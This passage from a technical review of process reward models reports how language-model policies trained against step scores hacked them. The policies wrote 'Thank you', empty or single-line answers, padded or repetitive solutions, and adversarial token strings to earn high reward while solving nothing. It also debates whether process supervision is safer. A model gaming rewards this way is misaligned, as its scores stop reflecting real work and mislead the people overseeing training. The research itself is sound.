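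The researchers added it to GRPO and to two algorithms, GiGPO and GraphGPO, that already give credit to steps by comparing attempts that pass through the same state. All of them trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The figures are success rates, without and with DM-PRM:

| Algorithm | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
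| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

DM-PRM's gains over GRPO are very large, but GiGPO and GraphGPO achieve most of them using outcomes alone. Compared with those two methods, the outside judgement adds 5 to 7 points in ALFWorld and 2 to 3.5 in WebShop. It also speeds up learning. On ALFWorld, GRPO with DM-PRM reached 80% validation success after 70 iterations and GiGPO after 120, while plain GRPO had not reached it when training ended at 150. Scoring took under 2% of the training time and cost less than $20 per run.

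Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward term is not a difference of potentials and can change what the policy converges to. Any difference of potentials gives an agent no net reward for walking in a circle. Only the wording of the question keeps their term from rewarding this, by telling the model to answer no when a step returns to a searched place without a reason.

Step scores can train the wrong behaviour even when each score is reasonable, as happened on WebShop. An untrained agent mostly buys the wrong product, so before training its purchases scored 0.08 on average and its searches 0.46, against 0.20 for all steps. With the formula above, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. The researchers fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases. The WebShop figures come from that version.

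A control run replaced the decision model with a simpler rule, which gave 1 to any valid step that had an effect and wasn't a repeat, and 0 to all other steps. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 iterations, it succeeded in 11.4% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model. Each figure comes from a single run.

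The decision model reads a record that includes whether the attempt succeeded, so its scores partly reflect the outcome. In ALFWorld, however, the kind of action explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did. In WebShop, 91% of the validation goals also occur in training because of how the standard software shuffles them, which weakens the WebShop results. DM-PRM still outperformed GRPO on a separate set of goals that the agent had never trained on.

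## What strong optimisation does to step scores

Benchmarks measure a PRM's accuracy on solutions from language models that were not optimised against its scores. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy write more of whatever the PRM scores highly, including text that it overrates. A scoring error too rare to affect a benchmark result can therefore dominate training.

Suppose a PRM rightly gives 0.5 to a policy's ordinary solutions to a hard problem, but wrongly gives 1 to one kind of worthless text, which makes up 0.1% of the policy's responses. Under the KL penalty described earlier, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales. The worthless text then grows to 13% of responses with $\beta = 0.1$, and to 96% with $\beta = 0.05$.

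Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested how much PRM scores depend on wording, before and after training a policy to raise them. When they reworded ordinary solutions without changing the mathematics, the scores from Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM fell by only 0.02 on average. They then trained a small policy to raise its score from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. On competition problems it had not trained on, the policy's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.64, but fell to 0.47 when its solutions were reworded. So 43% of the gain came from wording, which had hardly affected the scores of ordinary solutions. The comparison is loose because the two PRMs differ in size.

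Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. A hundred tokens, typically formatting and connectives such as "Therefore", raised the smaller Skywork PRM's average score on eight unseen solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork PRM's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38. But a larger PRM may only delay the decline in real performance, as larger ordinary reward models did in experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that Tiwari and colleagues cite.

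### Sums and minimums

The rule for combining step scores can mislead a policy even if each score is right. Take a five-step solution and a ten-step solution in which every step scores 0.8, and a response that consists of one harmless opening line scoring 0.99:

| Rule | Five steps | Ten steps | One opening line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

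If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a ten-step solution gets twice the reward of a five-step solution whose steps score equally well, so a policy can raise its reward by padding. Using the minimum step score gives both solutions the same reward and removes that incentive. However, a response that stops after its opening line can then score higher than either solution, because further steps can lower the minimum but never raise it.

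Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a training method called PURE around the minimum. People often use the minimum to choose between finished solutions, and the researchers argue that training should pursue the same goal. In PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its credit, and later steps get zero. To do this with existing training software, they replace each step score $r_i$ by

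$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and then add up the new scores from each step onwards in the usual way. A small $T$ (they used 0.1) puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. Their PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. For an invented solution with a mistake in its third step, and ignoring the baseline, the credit would be:

| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
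|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Summing step scores gives the most credit to the opening steps of a failed solution. Cheng and colleagues saw this in their runs, where one solution had three steps of planning followed by six steps of working, some of them wrong. The summed credit made the planning more probable and the wrong working less probable, and the policy learned to plan without solving anything.

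They trained the PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to reward three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. In one version, a program also rewarded right final answers, but only on a tenth of the problems. These are average accuracies on five mathematics tests:

| Policy | Before training | Answer check only, all problems | PRM only | PRM, plus answer check on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
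| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The PRM alone did about as well as the answer check, and the runs that used it needed about 30% as many iterations to reach the same accuracy on MATH. Combining the two did best, although 4.5 points of the 5.0-point lead over the answer check on Qwen2.5-Math-7B come from one test of 40 questions. The table shows only each run's best checkpoint, so it leaves out what happened later.

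With summed credit, training collapsed at iteration 25, even when the answer check was part of the reward. By iteration 80 the average had dropped to about 30%, well below the untrained model's. With minimum credit and no answer check, the policy kept improving for much longer, but at about iteration 270 the share of right answers fell sharply while the PRM's reward rose. Every run that relied on the PRM alone ended in reward hacking, with the policy writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. This PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless line doesn't reflect the fact that no solution follows.

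The baseline led to a different hack, in which the policy wrote its whole solution as a single step. In one version, the researchers subtracted the other responses' average step reward at every step, which penalised solutions with more steps. If two solutions each have a total reward of 0.8 and the baseline is 0.1 per step, a five-step solution ends up with 0.3 and a ten-step solution with −0.2.

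Adding the answer check on a tenth of the problems kept training stable, but not when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards. Some long and extremely repetitive responses then passed the answer check at iteration 361, and training had collapsed by iteration 365. Counting such responses as wrong hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

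Tiwari and colleagues observed the opening-line problem almost exactly as the table describes it. They rewarded a policy with the minimum score from the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM. Within 100 iterations, the policy had a perfect reward and an accuracy of zero, because it answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The search for token strings had failed to raise this PRM's scores on new problems, so resistance to one attack is a poor predictor of resistance to another. The unsupervised PRM of Gadetsky and colleagues resisted hacking better than its supervised counterpart, but a policy eventually exploited it in a similar way.

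Tiwari and colleagues' set-up made hacking likely. Their policy had 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of the AIME problems it trained on, so the PRM had little real progress to reward. The policies in the PURE experiments, by contrast, could already solve 61% to 72% of MATH problems. Tiwari and colleagues also go too far in concluding that PRMs detect fluency rather than check reasoning, because the Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.85 on average when they changed the numbers in a question so that the solution no longer fitted it. Oddly, the score fell by only 0.32 when they paired the solution with an unrelated question.

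### Two groups that gave up on step rewards

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of its reasoning model R1 and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, summarises the reasons given in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and keeping it up to date requires a separate retraining pipeline.

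Disputes over how to divide reasoning into steps and where the first error lies show that the first two difficulties are real. The claim that reward hacking is inevitable fits the PURE runs without an answer check but is too strong for the runs with one. DeepSeek also needed step scores less than most. R1-Zero, a version trained only with programmed checks of answers and format, improved from about 55% to 90% on the hardest level of MATH.

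The reward hacking that DeepSeek documents in most detail involved a reward model for the helpfulness of responses, not a process reward model. The reward kept rising during training while the policy's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse. This is evidence about learned rewards in general, but only weak evidence about whether scoring steps reduces or worsens hacking.

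Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, tried a wider range of step rewards. They trained three Qwen models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on two sets of artificial puzzles, and no combination of methods gave any of the models a useful signal on either set. In one set, the model works out the price of a dish from a chain of price comparisons, or answers "Unknown" if a link is missing. Liu, Dhole and colleagues divided the reasoning by sentences, line breaks and explicit tags. They scored the steps with a model judge, rules that checked the intermediate prices, and measures of the policy's uncertainty. They rewarded steps separately from answers and also tried mixing the two rewards.

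The failure of the price-checking rules is the most surprising, because a program can check a price far more reliably than a PRM can judge an argument. Step rewards also seemed likely to help with these puzzles, because with rewards for the final answer alone, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" to every price puzzle, which is right half the time. Inserting a correct worked solution into each group of responses did work, and raised one model from 50.0% to 99.3%. Perhaps the models wrote too few good steps for any reward to reinforce, but this is a guess, because the researchers describe these attempts in a short appendix without giving results for each one.

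Leading laboratories disclose little about the rewards used to train their 2026 models, so DeepSeek's 2025 account remains one of the most explicit. Surveys from 2026 still treat checks of the final result as the foundation. Zhang, whose survey covers work up to July 2026, credits rewards based on these checks with the breakthrough in reasoning models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that the less feedback rests on independent evidence, the more easily policies can exploit it.

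### Leaving the answer check in charge

One way to limit hacking is to use step scores only where the answer check gives no guidance. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does this for GRPO with eight responses per problem. Training uses the answer check alone when some responses are right and others wrong, and the step scores when all eight are wrong. All eight responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy were wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems at the start of training, and still on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

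For step $j$ of response $i$, VeriGate adds up the PRM's scores from that step to the end and compares the total with those of all the other steps in the group:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}.$$

Here $S_i$ is the number of steps in response $i$, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all these totals. The researchers also tried the product of the step scores as a reward for the whole response. The figures below are average accuracies of the small policy over six mathematics tests, with step scores used on every problem or only where all eight responses failed:

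| Reward from the PRM | Every problem | Only where all eight fail |
|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Sum of later step scores (VeriGate) | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Ordinary GRPO, which uses no PRM, averaged 24.8%. Restricting the PRM therefore made far more difference than the choice of formula. The reported improvement of about 20% is an average of the relative gains on each test. In percentage points the gain is 3.0, and about two-thirds of it comes from one competition test. A corrected version of GRPO, also without a PRM, reached 26.6%. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, VeriGate averaged 43.6% and GRPO averaged 42.0%.

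VeriGate's formula also brings back the problem with sums. Suppose a group contains two failed responses, one with five steps and one with ten, and every step scores 0.8. The average total, $\bar c$, is then 3.7. Six of the ten steps in the long response have totals above this average, but only one of the five in the short response does, so training favours the longer failure. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the weights stay the same if every total in a group is increased by the same amount or multiplied by the same factor. This rules out some kinds of hacking but not padding. The damage is limited because VeriGate uses step scores only when every response in the group fails.

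Scoring a policy with a PRM that was not used to train it takes little compute and can reveal hacking. The policy trained on the product averaged 0.51 from the Qwen PRM that had rewarded it, but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's PRM. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Fewer than 2% of each policy's answers were correct in this comparison, so VeriGate reduced the hacking without solving more problems.

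Other designs, such as PRIME and PURE, use the answer check throughout training. Agrawal and colleagues tried adding a correct-answer reward, at various weights, to every step on every problem and found no consistent benefit.

### Is process supervision safer?

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is inherently safer than outcome supervision because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a policy trained on outcomes may learn to produce the desired result by undesirable means. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, but they reported a negative tax because their PRM picked better answers than their ORM.

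Both claims go beyond the experiment, which did not train the generator on either scorer's output. PURE provides the best evidence that using step labels in training does not reduce performance. Its PRM was trained on the same human labels, and policies trained with that PRM performed as well as those trained with the answer check until the hacking began. Success with progress scores or implicit rewards based on final answers is less relevant, because these reward whatever leads to a right answer, even if no one would endorse the reasoning.

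Training a policy on step scores makes it safer only if the scorer rewards reasoning that people endorse and keeps doing so as the policy is optimised against it. The policy must also use the steps it writes to produce its answer.

On school maths problems, the PRM of Uesato and colleagues largely rewarded reasoning that people would endorse, since few of the right answers it selected had faulty reasoning. On the harder problems in ProcessBench, a PRM trained on PRM800K missed most of the errors in solutions that reached the right answer. The people who labelled PRM800K judged mathematics, and a correct calculation can still serve a harmful plan. Extending the argument to such plans would require labels for each step's purpose as well as its correctness.

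Lightman and colleagues' PRM held up under fairly strong optimisation, keeping its lead over the outcome reward model (ORM) even when choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem. If one solution in a thousand had been worthless text with a top score, a pool that size would have contained at least one such solution 84% of the time. But selection can only find text that the generator already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can make rare text common. In the PURE experiments, a PRM trained on the same labels failed every time it was used for reinforcement learning without an answer check.

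The answer check is an odd remedy here, because this argument favours step scores on the grounds that outcomes are an unreliable guide to good behaviour. It is also unavailable for many of the tasks where safety matters most. One alternative is to look for a PRM's weaknesses before training begins. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) optimises altered solutions against a fixed PRM's score, verifies the change in correctness separately, and keeps an indexed archive of the failures. Developers can check a new PRM against such an archive, but a pass doesn't show that the PRM has no other weaknesses.

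Models clearly benefit from writing out their reasoning, but the written steps don't always produce the answer. DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% of a set of competition problems from 2024, using 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average. GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and a majority vote over 16 of its attempts improved this only slightly. The models differ in many other ways, and a benefit from long reasoning doesn't mean that each line contributes to the answer. The boat solution's answer did not follow from its written steps, and research on hidden reasoning has also found models relying on considerations they do not write down. A reward for good steps could therefore train a policy to write acceptable reasoning while it reaches its answers in some other way.

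Lightman and colleagues also expected process supervision to make reasoning easier to read, and DeepSeek's experience supports the worry that reasoning can otherwise become hard to follow. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning increasingly mixed languages as training went on. A reward for keeping to one language prevented this. It left mathematics results about the same but made coding results slightly worse, so readability carried a small alignment tax in this case. The reward measured only the choice of language, not the quality of the steps.

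In 2022, Uesato and colleagues ran what is still the most direct test of the claim that PRMs are safer than outcome reward models. They trained policies on each kind of score and had people read the solutions. Faulty reasoning behind correct answers was rare, and about equally so with either score, so the test had little chance of showing that the PRM was safer.

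## Step scores for prose and other text without a right answer

Most of the methods so far need a final answer that a program can check, or steps that experts can call right or wrong. Prose often has neither. Two historians can write excellent accounts of why the First World War began without sharing a sentence, and a paragraph on railway timetables may be essential to one account and a digression in the other. Readers also disagree about what is good. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which introduces a reward model for stories, says creative writing is difficult to evaluate because of this subjectivity. Even scores for whole texts are unreliable. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 reward models on long responses and concluded that the models still lack the ability to judge such responses.

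*R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates matters of taste from faults such as ignoring the request, repeating a point, citing the wrong source or getting a fact wrong. A scorer can look for these faults without deciding what good style is.

The right step size depends on the fault. A scorer can detect repetition in a single clause, but usually needs a full sentence to check a factual claim and always needs the whole text to find an omission.

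### Three kinds of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) built their scorers on this principle in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their policy, a small model by today's standards, answered ambiguous factual questions using Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. They first trained it to imitate 1,000 human-written answers. Annotators then marked the errors in its answers to about 2,850 other questions, and the researchers trained a separate scorer for each kind of error.

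| Kind of error | Unit scored | Agreement between two annotators | Scorer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% |

The annotators could highlight any stretch of text, and two of them marked each of 300 answers. The two seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they mostly agreed on which sentences contained a false claim. The researchers therefore scored the larger units in the table instead of exact spans.

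Raw agreement somewhat overstates the annotators' consistency here. They found information missing from 75% of the answers, so two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree 62.5% of the time. The observed 85% agreement therefore corresponds to a κ of 0.6. For irrelevant text, where nearly half of the training labels mark errors, κ is roughly 0.66.

To train the policy, Wu and colleagues added the three scores together. Let scorer $k$ divide the answer $y$ into segments, with segment $j$ ending at token $T_j^k$. The reward at token $t$ is

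$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at the end of a segment and 0 elsewhere, so the reward includes each score only when its segment is complete. The weights $w_k$ are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The first two scorers return +1 or −1, and the completeness scorer can return any number. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

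One of their examples is the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitude. The answer first claims that it takes longer. This sentence is relevant but false, so it earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The next sentence correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there, and earns 0.3 + 0.5, plus 0.3 because the answer is now complete. The total is 0.9, so the answer gets a good reward despite opening with a mistake. As with any sum of step scores, each further sentence that is relevant and true raises the total, here by at least 0.8.

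The relevance scorer is meant to limit this, and it partly does. Removing it made answers about three-quarters longer, as the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the fact scorer, the policy answered directly but made things up. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the average length from 110 to 75 and made answers more relevant, but less factual and less complete. There is no correct setting, because the weights reflect someone's decision about how much background a reader wants.

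The same annotators also ranked four answers to each question, which took about six minutes, no less time than marking errors. A reward model trained on these rankings predicted which of two answers people preferred only 57.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for completeness. Wu and colleagues take this gap as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous than a specific fault. That is plausible, but a program made the completeness pairs by comparing answers with the annotators' corrected versions, and its rule may be easier to learn than a person's preference. The 77.8% for facts should be compared with the roughly 68% that a scorer would get by approving every sentence, on data with the same mix of labels as the training data.

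The annotators then compared the finished policies on 200 new questions. The policy trained on separate errors gave more complete answers than the one trained on preferences in 19.5% of cases and less complete answers in 9.5%, with the rest tied. It also made fewer errors of the other two kinds that the training targeted. On overall quality, the annotators preferred it in 30.5% of cases (61 answers) and the other policy in 24.5% (49 answers), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

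In a second experiment, the same researchers trained GPT-2 to continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Perspective, a classifier trained on millions of human labels, rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Write $P$ for its rating. The reward for sentence $j$ was the drop in the rating that the sentence caused:

$$r_j = P(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - P(y_1, \dots, y_j).$$

Like progress scores, these rewards cancel when added up, so their total depends only on the rating of the finished text. A single reward at the end, $1 - P(y)$, ranks finished texts in the same order. Yet the policy trained with sentence rewards reached a toxicity of 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the single reward and 0.192 before training. Each figure is the toxicity of the most toxic of four continuations, averaged over prompts. The policy trained with sentence rewards also produced slightly more fluent text by an automatic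 measure.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of better credit assignment, even though the two rewards agree about which texts are best. The researchers tuned each method separately and chose a drift penalty of 0.1 for sentence rewards and 0.3 for the single reward, and they had found that a stronger penalty leaves more toxicity. Perspective also supplied both the rewards and the final ratings, and no people read the results.

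### Reports scored section by section

Reports of several thousand words need larger steps. In *Breaking the Long Horizon* (November 2026), Xu, Hao and colleagues introduced SH-PRM, which scores a report one section at a time. They call the sections "paragraphs", but each has its own title in the outline and averages about 1,480 tokens.

The policy receives the question, the outline and all earlier sections, and writes eight versions of the next section. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each version three scores out of 5, for adherence to the section's title, coherence with the text before it and relevance to the question. The version's reward is the average of the three. As in GRPO, its advantage is that reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, a version with scores of 4.5, 3.0 and 4.5 has a reward of 4.0. If the group's mean is 3.4 and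 its standard deviation is 0.4, the version's advantage is +1.5.

All eight versions of a section continue the same text, which partly controls for context, since none can outscore the others by following a stronger introduction. But a section also gets no credit for its effect on later sections, such as when a definition in section one makes section four readable. Xu and colleagues describe the rewards of all other sections as interference. This is fair for earlier sections, which the current one can't change, but the rewards of later sections partly reflect its effects. Training also takes the earlier sections from a reference report, so the policy never practises continuing its own weaker text.

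The researchers tested three models on DeepResearch Bench, which sets 100 questions that each call for a long report. These are overall scores out of 100:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.49 | 35.85 | 26.09 |
| Best of 8 reports | 34.80 | 35.92 | 26.85 |
| One reward for the whole report | 33.42 | 36.03 | 27.60 |
| One overall score per section | 34.55 | 36.48 | 29.55 |
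| Three scores per section (SH-PRM) | 35.61 | 38.84 | 31.16 |

The headline result is that training with SH-PRM raised the model's score from 35.85 to 38.84. Its lead over training with a single reward for the whole report was 2.81 points. That lead reflects two changes: each section got its own reward, and the judge answered different questions about a section than about a whole report. A control run on the smallest Qwen model helps separate them. The researchers scored each section on the usual three questions but added the scores into one reward for the report, and the model reached 34.16. So about 0.7 points of SH-PRM's 2.2-point lead on this model came from scoring sections, and 1.5 came from giving each section its own reward.

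When the researchers dropped any one of the three questions, the 32-billion-parameter model scored between 35.03 and 36.36, less than with one overall score per section. Without the relevance question, it did worse than with no training. It would be odd for an average of two sensible scores to be that much worse than an average of three, so variation between training runs may explain part of the drop. Step size also mattered in a separate test on Qwen3-8B, where dividing reports into six segments gave the best score, 36.95. Eight or ten segments gave about 33, no better than a single reward.

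A larger problem is that Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supplied the rewards, also marked the finished reports. Xu and colleagues argue that any bias in the judge affects all methods equally, but it could favour the method that gives the policy the most precise feedback. If the judge favours bold headings and bullet points, for example, a policy trained with that method will learn to exploit this bias fastest and then score highest with the same judge. Bold headings and bullet points are among the improvements that the researchers highlight in their sample reports. A second judge, a Qwen model, also marked the reports from Qwen3-8B and put the untrained model, the single reward and SH-PRM in the same order. This makes a bias specific to Gemini a less likely explanation, but the two judges could share a bias.

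Three annotators ranked the three systems' reports on all 100 questions without knowing which system had written which report. They placed SH-PRM above the single reward in 56% of comparisons and above the untrained model in 60%, and the single reward above the untrained model in 56%. These win rates imply average ranks of 1.84 for SH-PRM, 2.00 for the single reward and 2.16 for the untrained model. The paper lists 1.84, 2.41 and 2.72, which cannot be right because the average ranks of three systems must add up to 6.

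The 56% preference is small. If all 300 rankings were independent, it would be about two standard errors above an even split. But there were three rankings per question, and if the annotators mostly agreed on each question, it would be only slightly more than one standard error above. The paper doesn't report how much they agreed. The annotators also ranked whole reports, which tests the trained policy and not the scorer. Nobody asked readers whether the sections that Gemini scored highly were better.

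### Rewarding the revision

Liu and colleagues score a different kind of step, the moment in a model's reasoning when it finds fault with its own draft. They first observed that long reasoning does little to improve writing. Reasoning raised one Qwen model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 24.6 to 73.9, but its score on WritingBench, a broad collection of writing tasks, only from 78.2 to 79.1. Models often checked their work and backtracked when solving mathematics problems, but they mostly planned when writing.

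The researchers first trained a model on 3,000 examples in which a writer revises a draft after a judge's criticism, reworded as the writer's own thoughts. Reinforcement learning followed. A model judge picks out every passage of the reasoning that names a problem and proposes a solution, then asks whether the problem is real, whether the proposal fits the criteria for the task, and whether the final text carries it out. The passage scores +1 if all three answers are yes and −1 otherwise. The process reward $R_p$ is the average of these scores. The answer reward $R_a$ is 1 if the judge prefers the final text to a good reference text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The two combine as

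$$R = \begin{cases} 0.25\,R_a + 0.75\,R_p & \text{if } R_a > 0, \\ 0 & \text{if } R_a = 0. \end{cases}$$

Ignoring the reasoning behind a losing text is a sensible guard against reward hacking, because the policy can't earn anything by criticising itself beautifully and then writing badly. But the weights lead to some strange rewards:

| Final text | Revisions that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the reference | All | 1.00 |
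| Level with the reference | All | 0.88 |
| Better than the reference | Half | 0.25 |
| Worse than the reference | Any number | 0 |
| Better than the reference | None | −0.50 |

A winning text scores lower than a losing one whenever fewer than a third of its revisions pass. Scoring a failed revision as 0 instead of −1 would prevent this.

The method still improved the writing of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its WritingBench score rose from 71.84 to 80.71 after it was trained to imitate the revision examples. Reinforcement learning with the answer reward alone raised the score to 82.22, and adding the process reward raised it to 83.80 while shortening the reasoning by about 20%. The process reward therefore contributed about 1.6 of the 12 points gained, and it made almost no difference on a translation test.

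This evaluation is less circular than the one for SH-PRM, because DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the rewards and other models marked the final texts. However, the share of good revisions rose sharply on a test called ProcessBench (unrelated to the mathematics benchmark), which applies the same three criteria as the reward, so that result is circular. Three human experts reviewed the judges' scores for 100 texts and agreed with them about 90% of the time, but they saw each score and its justification before deciding, which makes agreement easier. They reviewed scores for whole texts from another model, so the judgements of individual revisions remain unchecked.

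### Clinical notes

A doctor's note has no single correct wording, but it can contradict what the patient said. In *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a PRM to check notes that a language model writes from doctor-patient conversations. They focused on the section covering the patient's problems and treatment plan.

Physicians helped to define the steps. The name of each medical problem is one step, because coding and insurance depend on it, and each sentence under it is a separate step. An extra step after each problem covers whether its description is complete, and two final steps at the end of the note cover overall completeness and overall quality. Without the completeness steps, a PRM would tend to favour short notes, because they have less content that could be wrong.

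The errors in the training data are artificial. A Gemini model wrote false details, invented treatments and vague sentences, and a program either swapped these into good notes or deleted parts of the notes. On notes from a model it had not trained on, the PRM picked the good version over the damaged one in 98.8% of 80 cases. When it had to pick the note that physicians preferred out of three, it was right in only 56.2% of cases, where guessing would give 33.3%. Gemini Pro 1.5, prompted as a judge, was right in 50.0%, a difference of five notes. The researchers chose this PRM from many training variants because it scored highest on this preference test. Another variant picked the good note 97.5% of the time but the preferred one only 43.8% of the time.

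The gap between these two abilities is the most useful finding, because a physician may prefer one accurate note to another for its emphasis, order or brevity. Wang and colleagues then tested which ability matters more in practice. Several versions of the PRM each chose the best of 2,000 notes for the same conversation, and panels drawn from nine physicians compared the chosen notes without knowing their origin. Versions that did better on either test chose better notes, but predicting preferences well mattered more. This is one of the few studies in which experts judged what a prose PRM selects, though they judged whole notes rather than step scores.

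### Translation

Translation has the best human data, because professionals have marked errors in translations for years. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) describes the standard method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Annotators read each segment in the context of its document, highlight up to five errors and label each with a type and a severity. The final score is an average over annotators. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) uses professional annotations directly to train translation models. In its weighting, a major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1 and a complete failure to translate 25. A perfect translation scores 0, and one with one major and two minor errors scores 7.

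Marking every new translation by hand would be too slow for reinforcement learning. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) therefore used xCOMET, a model that predicts the location and severity of errors. They turned each severity into a number and gave it to every word in the error. These word rewards can distinguish translations that have the same overall score. In their example, two translations both score 70, one because of several slips and the other because of errors that could obscure the meaning. Policies trained on word rewards did better than policies trained on sentence scores in both human and automatic evaluation. The automatic measures included xCOMET itself but also simple counts of matching words, so the result doesn't depend only on the scorer used in training.

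Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *MT-RewardTree*, compared single tokens. At each point in a translation, they took the two most probable next tokens, had a model finish the translation three times from each, and scored the results with COMETKiwi, an automatic measure of translation quality. They labelled the token with the higher average score as the better one. A PRM trained on these pairs, using the implicit reward, picked the better token 66.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a PRM trained on pairs of separate translations of the same sentence, which need not start with the same words.

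COMETKiwi produced both the training labels and the test labels, so the 66.0% measures how well the PRM predicts COMETKiwi's preferences after three noisy rollouts. Those preferences may be only weakly related to a translator's. Feng and colleagues chose not to use the professional MQM annotations because they are expensive and don't provide pairs of alternative tokens. That is a good reason not to train on them, but they would still allow a better test. Someone could score translations that already carry MQM marks and see whether the token scores drop where translators found errors.

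### When readers disagree

All these scorers are meant to give each step a single score, even where readers disagree. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied how such disagreement affects scores for whole responses. They collected 31,250 human judgements of responses to 50 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Each item was judged by 25 people, compared with about three in most collections, who either rated one response from 1 to 5 or compared two. The researchers then compared the average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four model judges.

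The scores correlated much less with people's ratings when raters disagreed about the responses, or when the responses were of similar average quality. The second case matters because training often involves comparing several good versions of a passage. A reward model will still score one above another, and the policy will learn to favor that version even if readers as a group don't.

The correlation falls partly because the disputed responses have more similar average scores. Responses that divide raters tend to average near the middle, and any correlation shrinks when the items are more alike, just as height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than among the public. There is also no comparison with an individual human rater. If one rater's scores, compared with those of the other 24, lost just as much correlation on the disputed responses, the models would be no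 worse than people at handling disagreement.

Readers probably disagree about individual steps at least as much as they do about whole texts. Those who disagree about a story may be reacting to different parts of it, such as the opening or the dialogue. A scorer trained on their average rating of each paragraph could then favour passages that no one strongly likes or dislikes.

### A sound test

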